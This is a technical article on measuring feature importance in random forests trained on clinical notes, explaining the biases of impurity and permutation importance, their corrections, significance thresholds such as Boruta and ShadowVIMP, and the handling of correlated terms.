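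The bias comes mostly from the lower parts of the trees. Choosing splits by Gini impurity is equivalent to choosing them by the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of association. In a large group, chance affects this statistic equally for rare and common categories. Consistent with this, Boulesteix and colleagues found almost no bias when they allowed each tree a single split on 10,000 people. They then grew full-sized trees and counted the splits at each level on variants of four different frequencies. Down to about the third level, each frequency accounted for about a quarter of the splits. Below that, the share of splits on common variants grew, and beyond about level 25 almost no splits used the two rarest kinds.

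The trees stop splitting on rare variants because small groups often contain no carriers, and the same happens with rare words. If ten notes are drawn at random from the 100 in the heart failure example, there is a 58% chance that none contains "orthopnea", in which case a tree cannot split the group on that word. The chance that none contains "dyspnea" is 0.4%. Most splits deep in a tree only fit chance differences, and common words gain importance from them because they are nearly always available to split on.

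Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, confirmed the pattern by simulating ten uninformative variants with frequencies ranging from 0.05 to 0.50. Across a million repetitions of 100 cases each, impurity importance rose steadily with frequency.

In a table that records presence or absence, "common" means present in close to half of the notes. A word in 95% of the notes behaves like a word in 5%, because small groups of notes often all contain it. In a table of counts or length-scaled weights, a word in nearly every note still has many thresholds, so the first bias can raise its importance.

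This bias can mislead an analyst checking a clinical classifier in two ways. Ordinary words such as "today" or "daily" may rank above rare but important signs, so the analyst may suspect an artifact where there is only noise. The analyst may also miss a real artifact, because the signature of a doctor who wrote 3% of the notes may rank far below the terms that clinicians review, even if the forest relies on it for that doctor's patients.

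### Scoring splits on the notes that chose them

The third bias arises because the standard score uses the same notes to find the best split and to measure how good it is. A split never increases impurity on those notes, because d is squared in the formula. Each split on a worthless word therefore raises the word's score, and no later split can lower it.

Deep trees with small leaves make many such splits. Li and colleagues proved a limit on how large the combined score of all noise features in a tree can be on average, even in the worst tree:

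combined score of noise ≤ C × d × log(n × p) / m

In this formula, d is the maximum depth of the tree, n the number of notes, p the number of terms, m the minimum number of notes in a leaf, and C a fixed constant. The proof doesn't give the value of C, so the formula cannot predict the bias for a particular forest, but it shows which settings matter. With 1,000 notes, going from 500 to 12,000 terms raises the limit by only about 24%. Raising the minimum leaf size from one note to eight, as in the diabetes study, divides the limit by eight. These ratios are rough guides because the proof assumes that noise features are continuous and independent of the other features, and words in notes are neither.

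Deeper trees can make impurity importance much less accurate. In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker (2020) simulated 1,000 cases with ten features. Only one feature, which was binary, was related to the label, and it changed the probability of a positive label from 45% to 55%. Standard impurity importance ranked this feature fourth on average with trees of depth 3, and last in all 100 repetitions with trees of depth 10. They also added a column of random numbers to US census data and trained a forest to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the random column ranked third in importance.

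By default, scikit-learn grows trees until every leaf is pure, the setting most exposed to this bias. Its documentation warns that the scores can mislead for features with many unique values and suggests permutation importance as an alternative. Scikit-learn offers no corrected impurity score, and the release notes for *Version 1.9* (2026) do not list one.

Larger leaves are the simplest remedy. Li and colleagues expect little noise importance when the minimum leaf size exceeds the square root of the number of notes, about 32 for 1,000 notes. However, large leaves also reduce the importance scores of rare terms. In the heart failure example, a minimum of eight notes per leaf would stop most trees from isolating the five notes with "orthopnea", and the word's score would fall to nearly zero. Boulesteix and colleagues recommend trees of a size between full-sized trees and single splits, and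 suggest choosing the depth by cross-validation.

### Subtracting the scores of shuffled copies

Another correction, which Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed in 2008, keeps the deep trees and estimates how much of each score is due to chance. For every variable, they added a shadow feature, a copy of its column with the values shuffled among the rows. A word's copy has the same document frequency and split points as the original but no connection to the labels, so any importance it receives must be bias. They subtracted this importance from the original's score and averaged the results over up to 300 shuffles. Each shuffle requires a new forest on a table twice as wide, so the method is slow with thousands of columns.

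Nembrini and colleagues fit the same idea into a single forest:

1. Before training, the software draws one random reordering of the notes.
2. At each split, it draws candidate terms from a list twice as long as the vocabulary, in which every term appears once as itself and once as its shuffled copy.
3. To evaluate a copy, the software looks up the term's value in the reordered notes, so it never has to store a second table.
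4. If the best split uses the real term, the software adds the decrease to that term's score. If it uses the copy, the software subtracts the decrease from the same score.

Suppose the real splits on "today" add up to 0.030 and the splits on its copy add up to 0.031. The corrected score is −0.001, which correctly suggests that the word has no predictive value. If "orthopnea" gets 0.020 from real splits and 0.004 from its copy, its corrected score is 0.016. This puts it well above "today", which the standard score would have ranked first.

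In the simulation with ten uninformative variants, the corrected scores were centered on zero at every frequency. The correction also worked for variables with different numbers of categories. On genetic data from 364 people with 380,157 variants, a forest of 5,000 trees took 439 seconds with the standard score, 536 seconds with the corrected score, and almost six hours with permutation importance. Because noise terms get negative corrected scores about as often as positive ones, the scores can also be used in a significance test. The corrected score is available in the R package ranger.

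The method can make the forest's predictions worse because some splits use shuffled copies, so Nembrini and colleagues advise training a separate forest for prediction. The ranking then comes from a forest similar to the classifier, not from the classifier itself. To find out which terms a particular forest relies on, an analyst has to score that forest's own splits.

### Re-scoring splits on out-of-bag notes

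Li and colleagues computed the impurity decreases from each tree's out-of-bag notes, which played no part in choosing its splits, and found the result hardly better than the standard score. The reason is again the square in the formula. Dividing a group of notes in two cannot raise the average impurity, so even a meaningless split shows a decrease on out-of-bag notes unless both sides have the same share of positives. In deep trees, these decreases still add up in the scores of noise terms.

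A useful correction has to account for whether the out-of-bag notes differ in the same direction as the training notes. Zhou and Hooker do this by modifying Gini impurity, which for two labels is 1 − p₁² − p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are the labels' shares in a group of notes. They replace each square with the product of the label's share in the training notes and its share in the out-of-bag notes. When a term is equally common in both sets, this amounts to replacing d² with the product of d in the training notes and d in the out-of-bag notes.

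Suppose a tree splits 20 evenly mixed training notes on "today". Ten notes contain the word and 7 of them are positive, while 3 of the other ten are. The standard decrease within this group is 0.08. The corrected value depends on the out-of-bag notes:

| Out-of-bag positives with "today" | Out-of-bag positives without it | Corrected decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 |
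| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.04 |

If the word has no relation to the label, the out-of-bag difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the differences cancel over many splits. Zhou and Hooker proved that the expected score is zero for any feature that is independent of the label in every part of the data a tree could reach. In their test with ten features, the informative one ranked 1.69 on average in the deep trees, where the standard score had ranked it last. Subtracting shuffled copies did almost as well, with an average rank of 1.93.

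Li and colleagues derived a similar correction in a different way. When a note passes a split on a term, the share of positives in its group changes. They call the total of these changes the term's contribution to the prediction. In the heart failure example, a note with "dyspnea" moves from a group with 50% positives to one with 80%, a contribution of +0.3. A note without it moves to a group with 30%, a contribution of −0.2. Multiplying each note's contribution by its label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and averaging over the 100 notes gives (32 × 0.3 − 18 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.06. The same calculation for the negative label also gives 0.06, for a total of 0.12, which equals the standard impurity decrease. Li and colleagues showed that this equality always holds on the training notes. To correct the score, they compute the same average on out-of-bag notes instead.

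Li and colleagues compared several measures in eight settings that varied the data, the type of outcome and the leaf size. Each setting had five relevant features, and they measured how often each method ranked a relevant feature above a noise feature. Their corrected score beat the standard one in all eight settings and beat subtraction of shuffled copies in seven. Zhou and Hooker's version performed about as well as theirs. In the simulated data, Li and colleagues chose the relevant features from those with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for the standard score. The gain would probably be smaller in a table where every column records the presence or absence of a word.

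In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) shows that these out-of-bag corrections share a common idea and connects them to explanations of individual predictions. He also finds that SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features, have a similar bias when they include training data. So switching from impurity importance to SHAP doesn't avoid the problem. For this check, the out-of-bag corrections have an advantage over shuffled copies because they leave the forest unchanged and can score the classifier the analyst intends to use.

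### What the corrected scores still leave out

A corrected score averages zero for a term with no predictive value, but a single forest can still give such a term a positive score by chance. In simulations by Nembrini and colleagues and by Zhou and Hooker, these chance scores varied more for common variables and for those with many split points. In a table of 10,000 terms, the highest-scoring noise terms are therefore still likely to be common words. The analyst needs a threshold for distinguishing meaningful scores from chance, which neither correction provides by itself. Both corrections also leave the effect of co-occurring terms uncorrected.

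Re-scoring on out-of-bag notes also doesn't change the effect of coverage. "Orthopnea" would still score about a fifth as much as "dyspnea" because the difference between them isn't due to chance. Re-scoring also cannot raise the score of a rare sign for splits where the trees chose another word. If deep splits used "today" when "orthopnea" would have been better, re-scoring lowers the score of "today" but doesn't add the missed splits to the score of "orthopnea".

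Out-of-bag notes are a fair test only if they are independent of the training notes. If each row is a note, a phrase copied through one patient's notes can inflate the corrected score, as it does out-of-bag accuracy. Comparing the phrase with a shuffled copy of its feature doesn't solve this either, because shuffling scatters the phrase across unrelated patients and so underestimates how well it can fit the label. Using one row per patient, or sampling whole patients for each tree, avoids the problem. Neither step lowers the score of a ward's template phrase, because that phrase does predict the label within the hospital.

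The scores also don't show whether a term points toward or away from a diagnosis. Suppose "lungs clear" is in 8 positive and 32 negative notes of the heart failure example. Its d is −0.5, while that of "dyspnea" is +0.5, but squaring removes the sign, so both terms get the same decrease of 0.12. A reader who sees both near the top of the ranking could take both as signs of heart failure. The corrected scores don't show direction either. A negative value means that a term's splits failed on new notes or did worse than its shuffled copy, not that the term points to the absence of disease.

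The simplest way to show the direction of each term's association with the label is to print three more columns next to the ranking: the term's document frequency, the share of positives among notes that contain it, and the share among notes without it. For "dyspnea" these would be 40%, 80% and 30%, and for "orthopnea" 5%, 100% and 47%. A clinician can then see that "orthopnea" has a low score because it is rare. In the necropsy study, the same columns would have shown whether reports with the word "lesions" were more or less likely to describe urinary disease.

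These shares describe the notes as a whole, but a forest can use a word differently in different groups of notes. "Edema" might raise the predicted risk in notes without "dyspnea" and hardly change it in the others. The contributions that Li and colleagues define keep their sign, so an analyst can average them separately for each group. R-universe's *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure* documents an R package that computes these contributions and the corrected importance.

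## Computing permutation importance and separating words from noise

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained forest predicts after the analyst shuffles one term's values among the notes, so that "dyspnea", for example, appears in random notes. The analyst leaves the other columns unchanged and does not retrain the forest. Impurity importance instead adds up how much a term's splits reduced impurity during training, and Strobl and colleagues found that it favors terms with many possible split points. Permutation importance doesn't systematically favor those terms, because it is computed on notes that weren't used to choose the splits.

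### Two versions of the measure

The R package randomForest, which builds on Breiman's own code, measures the loss tree by tree:

1. Measure one tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag notes.
2. Shuffle the term's values among those notes and measure the accuracy again.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.
4. Do the same for every tree and average the differences.

As a formula:

importance = (1 / T) × Σ (A_t − A*_t)

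T is the number of trees, A_t is the accuracy of tree t on its out-of-bag notes, and A*_t is its accuracy after the shuffle. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, point out that the difference between A_t and A*_t is zero by definition for a tree that never splits on the term. If shuffling "dyspnea" lowers one tree's accuracy by 0.06 and another's by 0.03, and a third tree doesn't use the word, the word's importance is the mean of the three drops, 0.03.

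The whole-forest version needs held-out notes. The analyst scores the forest's combined predictions on them, shuffles the term's column, scores the forest again, and averages over several shuffles:

importance = S − (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_R) / R

Here S is the original score, and S_1 to S_R are the scores after each of R shuffles. According to *MDA for random forests* (2021), scikit-learn uses this version. The R package randomForestSRC combines elements of both versions by scoring the forest's combined vote on out-of-bag notes.

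Breiman described something close to that combination in 2001, but reported the percentage increase in the error rate instead of the loss in accuracy. In one of his examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from 16 votes. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error rate, and a forest that used only that vote had about the same error rate as one that used all 16. Percentage increases look large when a forest is accurate. If the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the increase is 100%, but if it rises from 20% to 21%, the increase is 5%, even though accuracy falls by one percentage point in both cases.

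The tree-by-tree and whole-forest versions can give different results for the same note. Suppose 80% of the trees label a note correctly before the shuffle and 60% do afterward. The tree-by-tree version records a loss of 0.2, but the whole-forest version records none because the majority is still right. If the share instead falls from 52% to 48%, the tree-by-tree version records a loss of 0.04 and the whole-forest version records a new error. The whole-forest version usually suits this check better because a hospital would use the forest's combined prediction. The tree-by-tree version is useful when there are too few notes to hold any out.

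### What changes on training notes

The scikit-learn function accepts any set of notes, but scores computed on the forest's training notes can make meaningless words look important. A fully grown tree labels nearly all of its training notes correctly, partly by splitting small groups on meaningless words such as "today". Shuffling "today" sends some of those notes to the wrong leaves, so accuracy falls and the word appears important. On held-out notes, the same splits do no better than chance, so shuffling "today" corrects about as many labels as it spoils, and the average drop in accuracy is near zero.

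Computing both scores can therefore reveal terms that the forest probably memorized, which score high on training notes and near zero on held-out notes. But the forest may still use a term that scores near zero on held-out notes. Shuffling the term may change many predictions but correct about as many as it makes wrong. The analyst can detect this by also counting how many held-out notes get a different label after the shuffle.

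A template phrase that predicts the label keeps its high importance score on held-out notes from the same hospital. This helps the check, because the analyst wants to see the phrase.

### The limit for rare terms

Shuffling a column can change a prediction only if it changes the value in that note. Suppose a column records whether a term is present, and a share f of the notes contain it. A note loses the term if it had it (probability f) and receives a value from a note without it (probability 1 − f). A note gains the term with the same probability, (1 − f) × f. The expected share of notes that change is therefore 2f(1 − f):

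| Document frequency | Expected share of notes changed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 48% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

Shuffling a term that appears in 2% of notes would lower accuracy by only 3.9 percentage points on average, even if every changed value made a correct prediction wrong. A doctor's signature might therefore determine the predicted label of every note that contains it and still rank below a common word that helps slightly in many notes.

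The heart failure example shows how close the actual losses come to this limit. "Dyspnea" appears in 40 of the 100 notes and "orthopnea" in 5. Suppose a classifier uses a single word and labels a note positive exactly when it contains that word. The expected loss in accuracy from shuffling the word is then

loss = 2 × f × (1 − f) × d

where d is again the share of positives among notes with the term minus the share among notes without it. The loss is 24 points for "dyspnea" and 5 points for "orthopnea". The formula for the impurity decrease of a first split differs only in having d² in place of d. Switching from impurity to permutation importance therefore doesn't remove the effect of coverage, and "orthopnea" still scores about a fifth as much as "dyspnea".

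Dividing each loss by its limit gives the loss per changed note, 0.50 for "dyspnea" and 0.53 for "orthopnea". An extra column with this ratio helps find rare but influential terms, but the ratio is unreliable for very rare ones. In 1,000 held-out notes, a term with a document frequency of 0.2% appears in only two, and one label that matches by chance can put the term at the top of the column.

If the column holds TF-IDF weights rescaled for note length, swapping two notes' values changes them even when both notes contain the term. The limit rises to 2f − f². The increase hardly matters at a frequency of 2%, where the limit is 3.96%. For a word in every note, such as "patient", the limit rises from zero to 100%, so the word's score can reflect how much the forest relies on note length.

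### Choosing a score when positives are rare

Accuracy is a poor score for permutation importance when few notes are positive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out notes are positive, and a forest identifies 10 of them with no false positives. Its accuracy is 96%. If shuffling one word makes it miss those 10 as well, accuracy falls only to 95%, even though the forest no longer identifies any positive notes.

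*An AUC-based Permutation Variable Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2012) explains why this happens. A tree trained on few positives labels a note positive only if it has a specific combination of values. Shuffling rarely creates that combination, so negative notes usually keep their predicted labels. It can easily destroy the combination in a positive note, but there are few positive notes, and the tree had already misclassified most of them.

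Their alternative replaces each tree's accuracy with its AUROC, computed from the tree's predicted probabilities for its out-of-bag notes. A tie between a positive and a negative note counts as half. The importance is the average drop in AUROC after the shuffle, over all trees whose out-of-bag notes include both labels. This gives positive and negative notes equal weight, however few the positives are.

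Janitza and her coauthors compared the two scores on simulated data with 15 informative variables and 50 noise variables, using 100 data sets for each setting. The scores performed about equally well when half of the cases were positive. With 500 cases and only 1% positive, the accuracy-based score ranked informative variables above noise no more often than chance. The AUROC-based score still separated them, but its ranking was far from perfect because there were only five positive cases. With 1,000 cases, neither score got much worse until fewer than 10% of cases were positive.

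Limiting the size of the trees makes the accuracy-based score less informative. Smaller trees have larger leaves, which are more likely to have a negative majority. If every leaf in a tree predicts "negative", shuffling a term can't change the tree's accuracy, so every term scores zero in that tree. The symptom forests described earlier labeled few or no notes positive, so their accuracy-based importances would have been close to zero, whatever words they had learned. AUROC can still change when shuffling alters the probabilities such a forest predicts.

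The limit for rare terms also does not apply to AUROC when positives are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes are positive, and one term appears in exactly those 20. A forest that relies only on this term has perfect accuracy. Shuffling the term lowers accuracy only to about 96.1%, but it lowers AUROC from 1 to about 0.5. An analyst who uses the whole-forest version can choose AUROC as the score.

Some software bases permutation importance on yet another score. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* describes a permutation method that uses the margin, which is the share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for any other label. If a note receives 87 votes for its correct label and 9 and 4 for two others, the margin is 0.78. The margin falls when some trees stop voting for the correct label, even if the majority still do. A permutation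 importance of 0.02 therefore means little unless the researchers name the score.

Readers can also mistake the drop for the effect of leaving a term out, but the forest is not retrained after the shuffle. A forest trained without the term could use others in its place and might lose much less. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score*, a study of sepsis in an emergency department, makes this mistake in its example of a model whose AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71 without a variable that has an importance of 0.09.

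### Repeating the shuffle and scaling the scores

A single shuffle gives a noisy score. If a term appears in 20 of 1,000 held-out notes, shuffling reassigns it to random notes, and the loss depends on which ones. Averaging over 25 shuffles reduces this noise by a factor of five. The tree-by-tree version needs fewer repeats because it reshuffles for every tree. More repeats are worthwhile when the score is AUROC and there are few positives.

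If only 20 held-out notes contain a term, its importance score depends on those 20 notes no matter how many times the analyst repeats the shuffle. The analyst can estimate the resulting uncertainty by resampling the held-out patients with replacement and recomputing the score. *Upward Lightning at the Gaisberg Tower*, a study of weather and lightning, addresses noise from both shuffling and limited test data by training on two-thirds of the data, shuffling variables in the remaining third, and taking the median drop in AUROC over all the test sets.

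With 10,000 terms and 25 shuffles per term, the whole-forest version needs 250,000 rounds of prediction. The analyst can skip every term that no tree splits on, since its score must be zero. In the diabetes forest described earlier, skipping them would have eliminated more than two-thirds of the features.

Many programs also offer a scaled score, or z-score, which divides the average loss by its standard error. Strobl and Zeileis (2008) give the formula:

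scaled score = average loss / (σ / √T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss across trees and T is the number of trees. If the average loss is 0.002 and σ is 0.02, the scaled score is 2.2 with 500 trees and 4.5 with 2,000. The score doubles even though the term is no more useful. Scaled scores from different forests are therefore not comparable, and more terms pass a fixed cutoff such as 2 as the forest grows. Breiman and Cutler proposed treating the scaled score as a test statistic. Szymczak, Holzinger and colleagues (2016), in *r2VIM*, advise against this because the analyst can choose the number of trees. The unscaled loss in accuracy or AUROC is easier to interpret in a report.

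### Why "top 20" is not a threshold

After ranking the terms by importance, the analyst has to decide how many to give clinicians for review. Many researchers choose a round number. Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowVIMP*, cite an Alzheimer's study that kept the 15 highest-ranking biomarkers, and other researchers have kept the top 10%. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, object that such a rule always selects some variables, even if none is related to the outcome.

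With thousands of terms, the highest scores produced by chance can look impressive. If 10,000 meaningless terms had normally distributed scores, the top 20 would all lie more than about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Clinicians could probably think of reasons why several of them would matter. A fixed cutoff, such as the top 20, can also leave out useful terms, because the 21st may be just as informative as the 20th.

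Some analysts use the absolute value of the most negative score as a rough threshold and keep the terms that score above it. A term with real predictive value should not have a clearly negative score, so the most negative score shows how far below zero chance alone can push a score. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix note that this threshold depends on a single term and tends to rise with the number of terms. A better threshold comes from a null distribution, which shows the scores terms receive when they have no relation to the label.

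### Comparing terms with shadow features

The simplest way to get a null distribution is to shuffle the labels among the notes, train a new forest, and record every term's importance. After many repetitions, a term's p-value is the share of shuffled runs in which it scored at least as high as with the real labels. Shuffling the labels preserves the terms' document frequencies and their associations with each other, but removes the effect of every informative term at once. A stricter method shuffles one term at a time and trains new forests for each. With 400 forests per term, as in the study that proposed it, 5,000 terms would require two million forests.

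Shadow features make it possible to compare all terms at once. The previous section used shuffled copies to subtract bias from impurity scores. The Boruta algorithm uses them to set a threshold for permutation importance:

1. The software adds a separately shuffled copy of every term's column to the table.
2. It trains a forest on the doubled table and computes the scaled permutation importance of every column.
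3. It finds the highest score among the copies and gives a hit to each real term that beats it.
4. It repeats this with new copies. A term is accepted once it has hits in significantly more than half of the runs and removed once it has hits in significantly fewer.

If a hit were as likely as heads in a coin toss, a term would get at least 18 hits in 20 runs only about 2 times in 10,000. The software stops when it has accepted or rejected every term or reached a set number of runs.

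Boruta sets its threshold at the highest score of any shuffled copy in the table, which causes problems when the variables are of different kinds. Müller and colleagues tested it on data with one informative two-category variable and four uninformative variables, one of which had 20 categories. Boruta selected the informative variable in only 47% of the data sets, probably because that variable had to outscore the copy of the 20-category variable, whose chance scores were much larger. Word columns may have a similar problem. Shuffling a common word changes many more notes than shuffling a rare one, so its chance scores can vary more, and a rare sign then has to outscore the shuffled copies of common words.

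Shuffling each word separately also removes the correlation between words that occur together. In a simulation with 12 uninformative variables, four of them strongly correlated, Boruta wrongly selected each of the correlated variables in 34% to 37% of the data sets and each of the others in 5% to 11%. Correlation can raise the permutation importance of uninformative variables, and separately shuffled copies do not reproduce this effect.

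### Mirroring the negative scores

Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix found a way to build a null distribution without any shadow features or extra shuffles of the labels. Terms with negative or zero scores are probably uninformative. If chance pushes scores up as often as down, the positive half of the null distribution should be a mirror image of the negative half. Their test works as follows:

1. Split the notes into two halves and train a forest on each.
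2. Compute each forest's permutation importance on the half it did not use, and average each term's two scores.
3. Collect the negative scores, the zeros, and the negative scores with their signs reversed.
4. Calculate a term's p-value as the share of this collection that exceeds its score.

Suppose 4,000 terms have negative scores and 500 have scores of zero. The collection then contains 8,500 values. If 17 of them are higher than the score of "orthopnea", its p-value is 17/8,500, or 0.002.

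The test uses separate halves because ordinary out-of-bag scores are not symmetric around zero. Different trees share many training notes, so they can pick up the same chance pattern, which repeatedly raises the same meaningless variable's score. Janitza and her coauthors saw a similar effect when they divided the data into three or more parts, because the forests then shared some training cases. With two halves, the forests share none, and the null scores in the team's tests on five cancer data sets were nearly symmetric. However, each forest trains on only half of the notes. Standard impurity importance cannot be mirrored because it has no negative values, but Nembrini and colleagues showed that their corrected impurity score can be used in the same test without splitting the notes.

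Tables of words create a problem that was less serious in the five cancer data sets. Most word columns contain mainly zeros, and many terms may never appear in a split. Suppose 400 of 10,000 terms have negative scores, 9,000 have scores of exactly zero and 600 have positive scores. The collection contains 9,800 values, of which only 400 are positive. Every term with a positive score then has a p-value of at most 400/9,800, or 4.1%, so it passes a 5% threshold. The analyst can avoid this by leaving out the terms that no tree used. Building separate collections for rare and common terms would also be sensible, if each has enough negative scores.

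### Controlling for thousands of tests

Even correct p-values need a strict threshold when there are thousands of terms. At the 5% level, 10,000 uninformative terms would produce about 500 false selections. The two usual corrections are the Holm procedure, which limits the chance of making even one false selection, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false selections among the selected terms. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually enough for this check, since a few meaningless words on a list of 60 do little harm, whereas Holm may remove words that the forest uses.

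Both corrections can require very small p-values, a problem that ShadowVIMP addresses. Like Boruta, it adds a shuffled copy of the whole table, but it shuffles complete rows, so "shortness" and "breath" still occur together in the copy even though neither is connected to the labels. The software trains a new forest on each new shuffle, 1,000 times by default in its final stage, and compares each term's median score with the scores of its copy.

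With 1,000 runs, the smallest p-value this comparison can give is 1/1,001. For 5,000 terms, a strict correction at the 5% level starts at 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001, which would take about 100,000 runs. Müller and colleagues avoid this by pooling the scores of all 5,000 copies, which gives five million scores over 1,000 runs. Before pooling, they subtract each copy's average score and divide by its standard deviation, then rescale the real term's scores with the same two numbers. A common word is therefore still compared with the chance scores of a common word. To save time, the software first runs 30 forests and drops terms with p-values above 0.30, then runs another 120 and drops those above 0.15.

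Müller and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 100 cases and 5,000 variables, of which either 30 or 150 were informative, in correlated groups. The table gives averages over 100 data sets. The results for ShadowVIMP and the mirror test include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, but those for Boruta do not, because it produces no p-values.

| Method | Found, of 30 | False share of selections | Found, of 150 | False share of selections |
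|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowVIMP | 76.3% | 4.6% | 96.4% | 4.1% |
| Boruta | 70.1% | 11.1% | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Mirror test | 64.0% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 7.1% |

ShadowVIMP found the most informative variables in both settings and kept the share of false selections below 5%. The difference was larger with the Holm procedure. In the setting with 30 informative variables, ShadowVIMP made at least one false selection in 3% of the data sets, and the mirror test did so in 61%. In the simulation with 12 uninformative variables, ShadowVIMP selected 5.6% of them before any correction, compared with 17.2% for Boruta. These results are good, but the large simulations used continuous variables, and sparse word columns could behave differently. The method is therefore worth testing on notes with shuffled labels, where it should select almost nothing.

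The choice of multiple-testing correction can matter more than the choice of method. On data from 333 people with and without cognitive impairment, ShadowVIMP selected 16 of 130 variables with the Holm procedure, 46 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 60 with no correction. An analyst should choose the correction before seeing which words it removes.

ShadowVIMP took about 20 minutes on the simulated data with 100 cases and 5,000 variables, Boruta took 1 to 15 minutes, and the mirror test took less than one minute. Thousands of notes would take longer. The p-values assume independent rows, so the table should have one row per patient.

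These tests cannot distinguish symptoms from artifacts. For example, a template phrase that predicts the label will pass easily. The tests may also miss a rare signature that the forest relies on, because shuffling it changes few notes. The threshold helps clinicians avoid interpreting noise, but the analyst should still separately check rare names, codes and template phrases that fall below it.

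### Stability across seeds and patients

The analyst can check how much of the ranking is due to the forest's random choices by training it again on the same notes with a different seed. If the top terms change places, the forest probably needs more trees, though adding them may not make the ranking fully stable. In the data on cognitive impairment, Müller and colleagues still saw enough variation between forests of 10,000 trees each to change the order of the highest-scoring variables.

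Szymczak and colleagues turned this variation into a selection rule. They trained ten forests with different seeds and divided each variable's score by the absolute value of the lowest score in the same forest. They selected a variable only if its scaled score exceeded a chosen factor in all ten forests. They tested the rule on about 555,000 genetic variants with no relation to the simulated disease. A factor of 1 selected between 7 and 13 variants, depending on the settings, while a factor of 5 selected none. When they gave nine variants a real effect, every variant selected with a factor of 5 was one of those nine or correlated with one of them, but this factor missed weak effects more often than a factor of 1.

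To check whether the ranking would hold for other patients, the analyst can train perhaps 50 forests, each on a random 80% of the patients, and record how often each term passes the threshold. Changing only the seed does not test this, because every forest is trained on the same notes. A word that passes in 49 of 50 runs deserves more attention than one that passes in 12. The patients should be sampled without replacement. Otherwise, one copy of a note can be in a tree's training sample while another is out-of-bag, so the tree is tested on a note it was trained on.

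Stability is not evidence that a ranking is correct. Nembrini and colleagues cite research in which impurity rankings changed less than permutation rankings when the data changed slightly. A bias toward common words can produce this stability, since the same words are common in every sample. A ward's template phrase will also pass in nearly every run.

### Telling which measure a paper used

Published rankings often don't make clear which importance measure produced them, and are sometimes labeled with the wrong one. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained tree ensembles on US survey answers to identify people who had misused prescription opioids. They call their importance measure permutation-based, but they define it as impurity importance, which sums how much a variable's splits improve the splitting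 criterion across all the trees, with more weight for splits that more cases reach. They extracted the scores with MATLAB's predictorImportance function, which also sums the improvements from splits and doesn't shuffle any values.

Several details can help a reader identify the measure:

| Detail | Impurity importance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reduction in impurity, Gini or the splitting criterion | Loss of accuracy or AUROC after shuffling |
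| Data | Training notes | Usually out-of-bag or held-out notes |
| Negative scores | None, unless corrected | Common for uninformative terms |
| Sum of scores | Often rescaled to 1 | No fixed sum |

The software's default settings can also suggest which importance measure a paper reported. As DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R* shows, the randomForest function in R returns only impurity importance unless the user asks for permutation importance. A paper that used the default call and doesn't mention shuffling therefore probably reported impurity importance. If a paper reports that shuffling a yes-or-no term found in 2% of notes lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, the figure exceeds the limit for rare terms and must be something other than a plain loss of accuracy.

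The distinction affects how to read Washton and Toma's results. Lifetime alcohol use ranked first, followed by lifetime heroin use (0.75 of the top score), age category (0.70) and marital status (0.66). Sex ranked eighth (0.07). Age category and marital status have more than two possible answers, so if each was a single column, the extra split points may have raised their scores. Readers who believed the label "permutation-based" would have no reason to suspect this bias.

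## Handling words that occur together

Both importance measures give every term its own score. Such scores are hard to interpret when several terms carry the same information, and clinical notes are full of such terms:

- **Synonyms and abbreviations.** A doctor may write "shortness of breath" in the history and "SOB" or "dyspnea" in the assessment.
- **Phrases and their parts.** Every note that contains "chest pain" also contains "chest" and "pain".
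- **Drugs.** "Metformin" appears mostly in notes that also mention diabetes.
- **Template sentences.** A ten-word template sentence adds the same ten words to every note that uses it, which can produce ten nearly identical columns.

Statisticians call such columns correlated. They speak of multicollinearity when the other columns largely determine the values of one column.

### How three perfect terms can all score zero

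Suppose half of the notes are positive, and "dyspnea", "edema" and "furosemide" (a drug for fluid retention) each appear in every positive note and in no negative one. A forest has 100 trees with one split each. Each tree chooses its split from a random selection of terms, so 34 trees split on "dyspnea", 33 on "edema" and 33 on "furosemide". The forest labels every note correctly.

Shuffling "dyspnea" changes its value in about half of the held-out notes, and the 34 trees that use the word mislabel those notes. The other 66 trees still form a correct majority, so accuracy stays at 100%. Shuffling "edema" or "furosemide" leaves 67 correct votes. All three words therefore score zero in the whole-forest version of permutation importance, although they are the only words the forest uses. AUROC doesn't fall either, because every positive note still gets at least 66% positive votes and every negative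 note at most 34%.

Grouped permutation shuffles several related terms together, applying the same reordering of notes to each term. Each note then receives either all three words or none, so every tree mislabels the same half of the notes and accuracy falls to 50%.

The tree-by-tree version divides the importance among the words instead. Shuffling "dyspnea" lowers the accuracy of each tree that uses it from 100% to 50% and doesn't affect the other trees, so the average loss in accuracy across all trees is 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17. Impurity importance is also 0.17 here, because each split lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.

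| Measure | dyspnea | edema | furosemide | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, whole forest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Permutation, tree by tree | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.50 |
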